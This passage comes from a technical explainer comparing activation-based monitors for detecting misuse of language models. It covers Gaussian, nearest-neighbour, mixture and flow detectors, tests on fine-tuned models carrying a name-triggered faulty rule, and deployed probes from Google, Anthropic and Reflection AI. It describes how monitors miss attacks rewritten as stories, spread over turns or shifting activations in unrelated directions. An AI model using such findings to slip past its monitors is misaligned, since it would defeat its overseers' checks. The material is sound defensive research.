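A nearest-neighbor detector has to store the benign examples. At d = 4096 and 16-bit precision, 20,000 examples take about 164 megabytes per layer, compared with 34 megabytes for an inverse covariance matrix. An exact search takes about five times as many multiplications as computing the squared Mahalanobis distance, D².

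Neighbours can also be uninformative in high dimensions. If activations were Gaussian with equal variance in all 4,096 directions, the nearest of 20,000 benign examples would be only about 4% closer than the average one. Real activations have much more structure, so their neighbours are more informative. But Euclidean distance gives high-variance directions the most weight, and a massive activation can determine which examples count as neighbours. Whitening the activations first avoids this, but makes the detector depend on the estimated covariance again.

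#### Mixtures

A mixture detector scores an input by how improbable it is under the whole mixture. Each component needs its own covariance matrix, which is presumably why Chen and colleagues used diagonal matrices and could fit up to 100 components.

Shafran and colleagues' mixtures are an intermediate design, with about 45,000 numbers to learn per component. They fitted their largest mixture to 100 million activations, an average of about 3,100 per component. At that ratio, 206,000 safe examples would support only about 66 components. A monitor that reads one activation per conversation would need 100 million conversations to match the largest mixture's training data.

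Modelling correlations within small clusters can also make detection worse. Chen and colleagues tried a separate Mahalanobis distance for each cluster of sparse features. The method's best AUROC was 0.848 on LLaMA3-8B, compared with 0.937 for a plain sum of differences, and 0.770 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.915. They attribute the lower scores to poorly estimated covariances, since the clusters contained only tens of examples per feature.

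#### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a neural network f that converts activations into a simple distribution and can be run in reverse. If q is the density of the simple distribution, the density of an activation x is given by

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The last term accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. If f is whitening and q is a standard Gaussian, J is constant and the formula reduces to a constant minus half of D². A Gaussian monitor is thus the special case in which the transformation is linear. A flexible network can fit tails, clusters and curves as well, but it has to learn them from benign examples, and a builder with no harmful examples can't easily tell whether the extra flexibility helps detection. Flexibility also doesn't fix the dilution of a small shift across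 thousands of directions.

### Tests on "quirky" models

Johnston and colleagues compared these approaches on their fine-tuned models, which apply a faulty rule when a prompt contains certain names. They fitted each detector to easy questions that the model answered correctly, then tested it on harder questions with unfamiliar names. Normal test examples therefore also differed from the reference set, as they would in real use.

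The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on three arithmetic tasks, combining scores across layers, and the average over all the tasks that Johnston and colleagues kept for that model:

| Detector | Addition | Modular addition | Multiplication | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.762 |
| Density from a normalizing flow | 0.489 | 0.497 | 0.882 | 0.581 |
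| Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output | 0.999 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.737 |
| Number of newly active sparse features | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.737 |

The last detector counts the sparse features that are active for a new input but were never active in the reference examples. It did about as well as Mahalanobis distance, even though it ignores how strongly each feature is active.

The flow's density performed poorly, but this is weak evidence against flows because Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the base model, before the fine-tuning that created the faulty behaviour. The density therefore probably measured how typical an activation was for the base model rather than how closely it resembled the reference examples. Fitting a Gaussian to the flow's outputs for the reference examples recovered most of the performance.

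AUROC depended much more on the task than on the detector. Averaged over all detectors, AUROC on Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.42 and 0.53 for the five others. In three of the others, Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. In the remaining two, answering questions about city populations and judging sentiment, Llama had learned the rule, but detection was still close to chance.

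On Mistral 7B, detectors also worked on several non-arithmetic tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.91 for questions about populations and 0.80 for questions about a city's hemisphere. They failed on science questions, where over 99% of the easy reference answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard test answers were "false". A shift that large makes normal examples look anomalous too.

Detectors that read activations mostly succeeded and failed together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse features. Combining several of these detectors is therefore unlikely to help much.

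The ranking of the best two methods is also uncertain. On Mistral, Johnston and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.846 for the local outlier factor and 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance. In earlier results from the research group EleutherAI, on nearly the same tasks, Mahalanobis distance scored higher, at 0.871, while the local outlier factor again scored 0.846. EleutherAI found that using only the highest-variance directions lowered the Mahalanobis score to 0.796, which is more evidence that the discarded directions can matter.

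Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that could use the unlabelled test examples. One whitens these examples with the reference covariance and gives extra weight to directions in which they vary more than expected. This raised average AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It reduces the dilution problem by finding a useful direction without labels. However, their test data contained many anomalies. Misuse in real traffic is rare and would hardly change the variance in any direction.

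### Modelling the classes or learning the boundary

LDA derives its linear rule from a model of how activations are distributed in each class. A logistic probe models only the probability that an activation x is harmful:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀx + b)))

A logistic probe chooses w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. As with softmax, Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to the logistic form, but other distributions do too, so the probe works under weaker assumptions than a Gaussian monitor.

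#### How much labelled data each one needs

If the Gaussian model is right, LDA learns more from each labelled example. The statistician Bradley Efron calculated the difference in 1975. Suppose that the classes are equally common, have a shared covariance, and are Δ standard deviations apart after whitening. With n examples, far more than the number of coordinates, the error in LDA's weight along a direction unrelated to the label has variance

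(4 + Δ²) / n

and the error in the logistic probe's weight has variance

1 / (n × average of p(1 − p))

The 4 comes from estimating the two means, and the Δ² comes from estimating the covariance. In the logistic formula, p(1 − p) is largest at the boundary, where p is one half, and close to zero for examples that clearly belong to one class. A logistic probe therefore learns mostly from borderline examples, which are rare when the classes are far apart, while LDA uses every example to estimate the means and the covariance.

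Dividing LDA's variance by the probe's gives the share of the labelled data that LDA needs to reach the same accuracy:

| Distance between classes (Δ) | Share of the data that LDA needs | Examples a logistic probe needs for every 1,000 for LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 1,005 |
| 2 | 90% | 1,110 |
| 3 | 64% | 1,560 |
| 4 | 34% | 2,920 |

Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan made a related argument in 2002 about naive Bayes, a simpler Gaussian model that treats coordinates as independent within each class and corresponds to LDA with a diagonal covariance. They showed that the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of coordinates, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. With plenty of data, logistic regression is at least as accurate, because naive Bayes ignores correlations between coordinates. The logarithmic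 rate doesn't apply to full LDA, which has to estimate those correlations and needs several examples per coordinate.

#### When the Gaussian model is wrong

LDA's advantage can disappear when activations aren't Gaussian. Extreme values are squared in the covariance, so one massive activation can change all of LDA's weights. If the same example is far on the correct side of a logistic probe's boundary, it has almost no effect on the probe's weights, because the predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1.

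But a logistic probe overfits badly without a penalty on large weights. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear rule can usually separate up to about 8,000 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The penalty works much like shrinkage in LDA.

The earlier results on language models roughly fit this pattern. Shrinkage LDA beat a tuned probe in some of Qu's tests, which used at most ten examples per class, while a penalised logistic probe did better in Lee, Seo and Lim's tests, which used thousands of examples. A builder with a few hundred harmful examples can compare both methods on held-out data with almost no extra work.

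#### What a one-class monitor still offers

Even a few harmful examples can improve detection more than a better model of the benign density. In the earlier calculation with a shift of 3 standard deviations, LDA trained on 200 harmful examples caught about 20% of harmful inputs, while the one-class monitor caught 1.3%.

The advantage depends on new harmful inputs shifting activations in a direction similar to the one that LDA or the probe has learned. If a new attack shifts activations by r standard deviations at an angle θ to that direction, the score changes by only r cos θ. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. A shift of 17 standard deviations in an unrelated direction would therefore move the score by 0.27 standard deviations, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be about 2%. A one-class monitor would catch about three-quarters of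 the same attacks, because it responds equally to shifts in any direction.

Attacks that aim at similar harms probably share much of their direction, so real probes should generalise better than this. At an angle of 80 degrees, the same shift would move the score by almost 3 standard deviations, and the probe would catch 73% of the attacks, about as many as the one-class monitor.

### What developers use

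Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI have published detailed accounts of activation probes for misuse. All three train classifiers on labelled examples.

#### Google's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They say their findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Cyberattack requests are hard to detect mainly because they closely resemble legitimate security work.

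They compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to act as a classifier:

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | Flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
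| Attacks with known jailbreaks added | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that the language model did. Using the language model only for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either one alone, although these estimates were very uncertain.

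The training data contained neither the known jailbreaks nor the stories. The probe handled the jailbreaks well but missed many of the stories, so a learned boundary can generalise to some unfamiliar attacks and fail on others. Kramár and colleagues didn't test a one-class monitor. It might have caught some of the stories, but it might also have flagged many of the harmless security questions, which are unusual compared with everyday traffic.

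#### Anthropic's reuse of activations

In a research study, not a deployed system, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about making biological weapons. The best linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model and needed almost no extra computation.

A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier tested. Scoring each token, smoothing the scores and taking the highest worked much better. A Gaussian monitor that reads averaged activations could also miss short dangerous passages.

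Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that nobody had attacked these probes directly. Their test attacks came from people trying to defeat other classifiers. Anthropic's later system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses a linear probe as its first stage.

#### Reflection AI's cyber probe

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI trained their recurrent network on activations from one layer of the company's 501-billion-parameter Beam model. They used over a million labelled pieces of conversation, each containing a single request, action or explanation. A language model labelled each piece by answering a series of policy questions. Detection was still improving with more training data when they reached a million pieces.

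With a threshold calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces in new sessions. A separate language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7% by reading the text. The probe's recall also depended heavily on the chosen false-positive rate, falling to 65% at a threshold calibrated to flag 1% of sessions.

At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 10.8% of all pieces labelled harmless, with a rate of 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions and 21% in sessions that also contained something harmful. Alfano and colleagues looked through some of the pieces from the mixed sessions and judged that many did appear harmful, so labelling errors probably account for part of the 21%.

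They also replayed successful attacks by an automated attacker that had received no feedback from the probe. With attacks counted as blocked if the probe flagged them by the end of the response, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. An attacker that could learn from the probe's decisions would probably do better.

#### Gaussian monitors in production

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not described using a Gaussian monitor in production. Alfano and colleagues' overview of seven representative probes, including designs from all three companies, lists only trained classifiers. In 2022, Anthropic tested Mahalanobis distance on datasets of requests, not in a deployed monitor. Companies don't disclose all their safeguards, so some may use a Gaussian score internally, perhaps to select unusual conversations for human review.

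These developers have good reason to prefer trained probes. They are looking for specific harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and can generate tens of thousands of labelled examples or more. Many of their users also make unusual but legitimate requests, and a monitor that flags anything unusual would interrupt those users most often.
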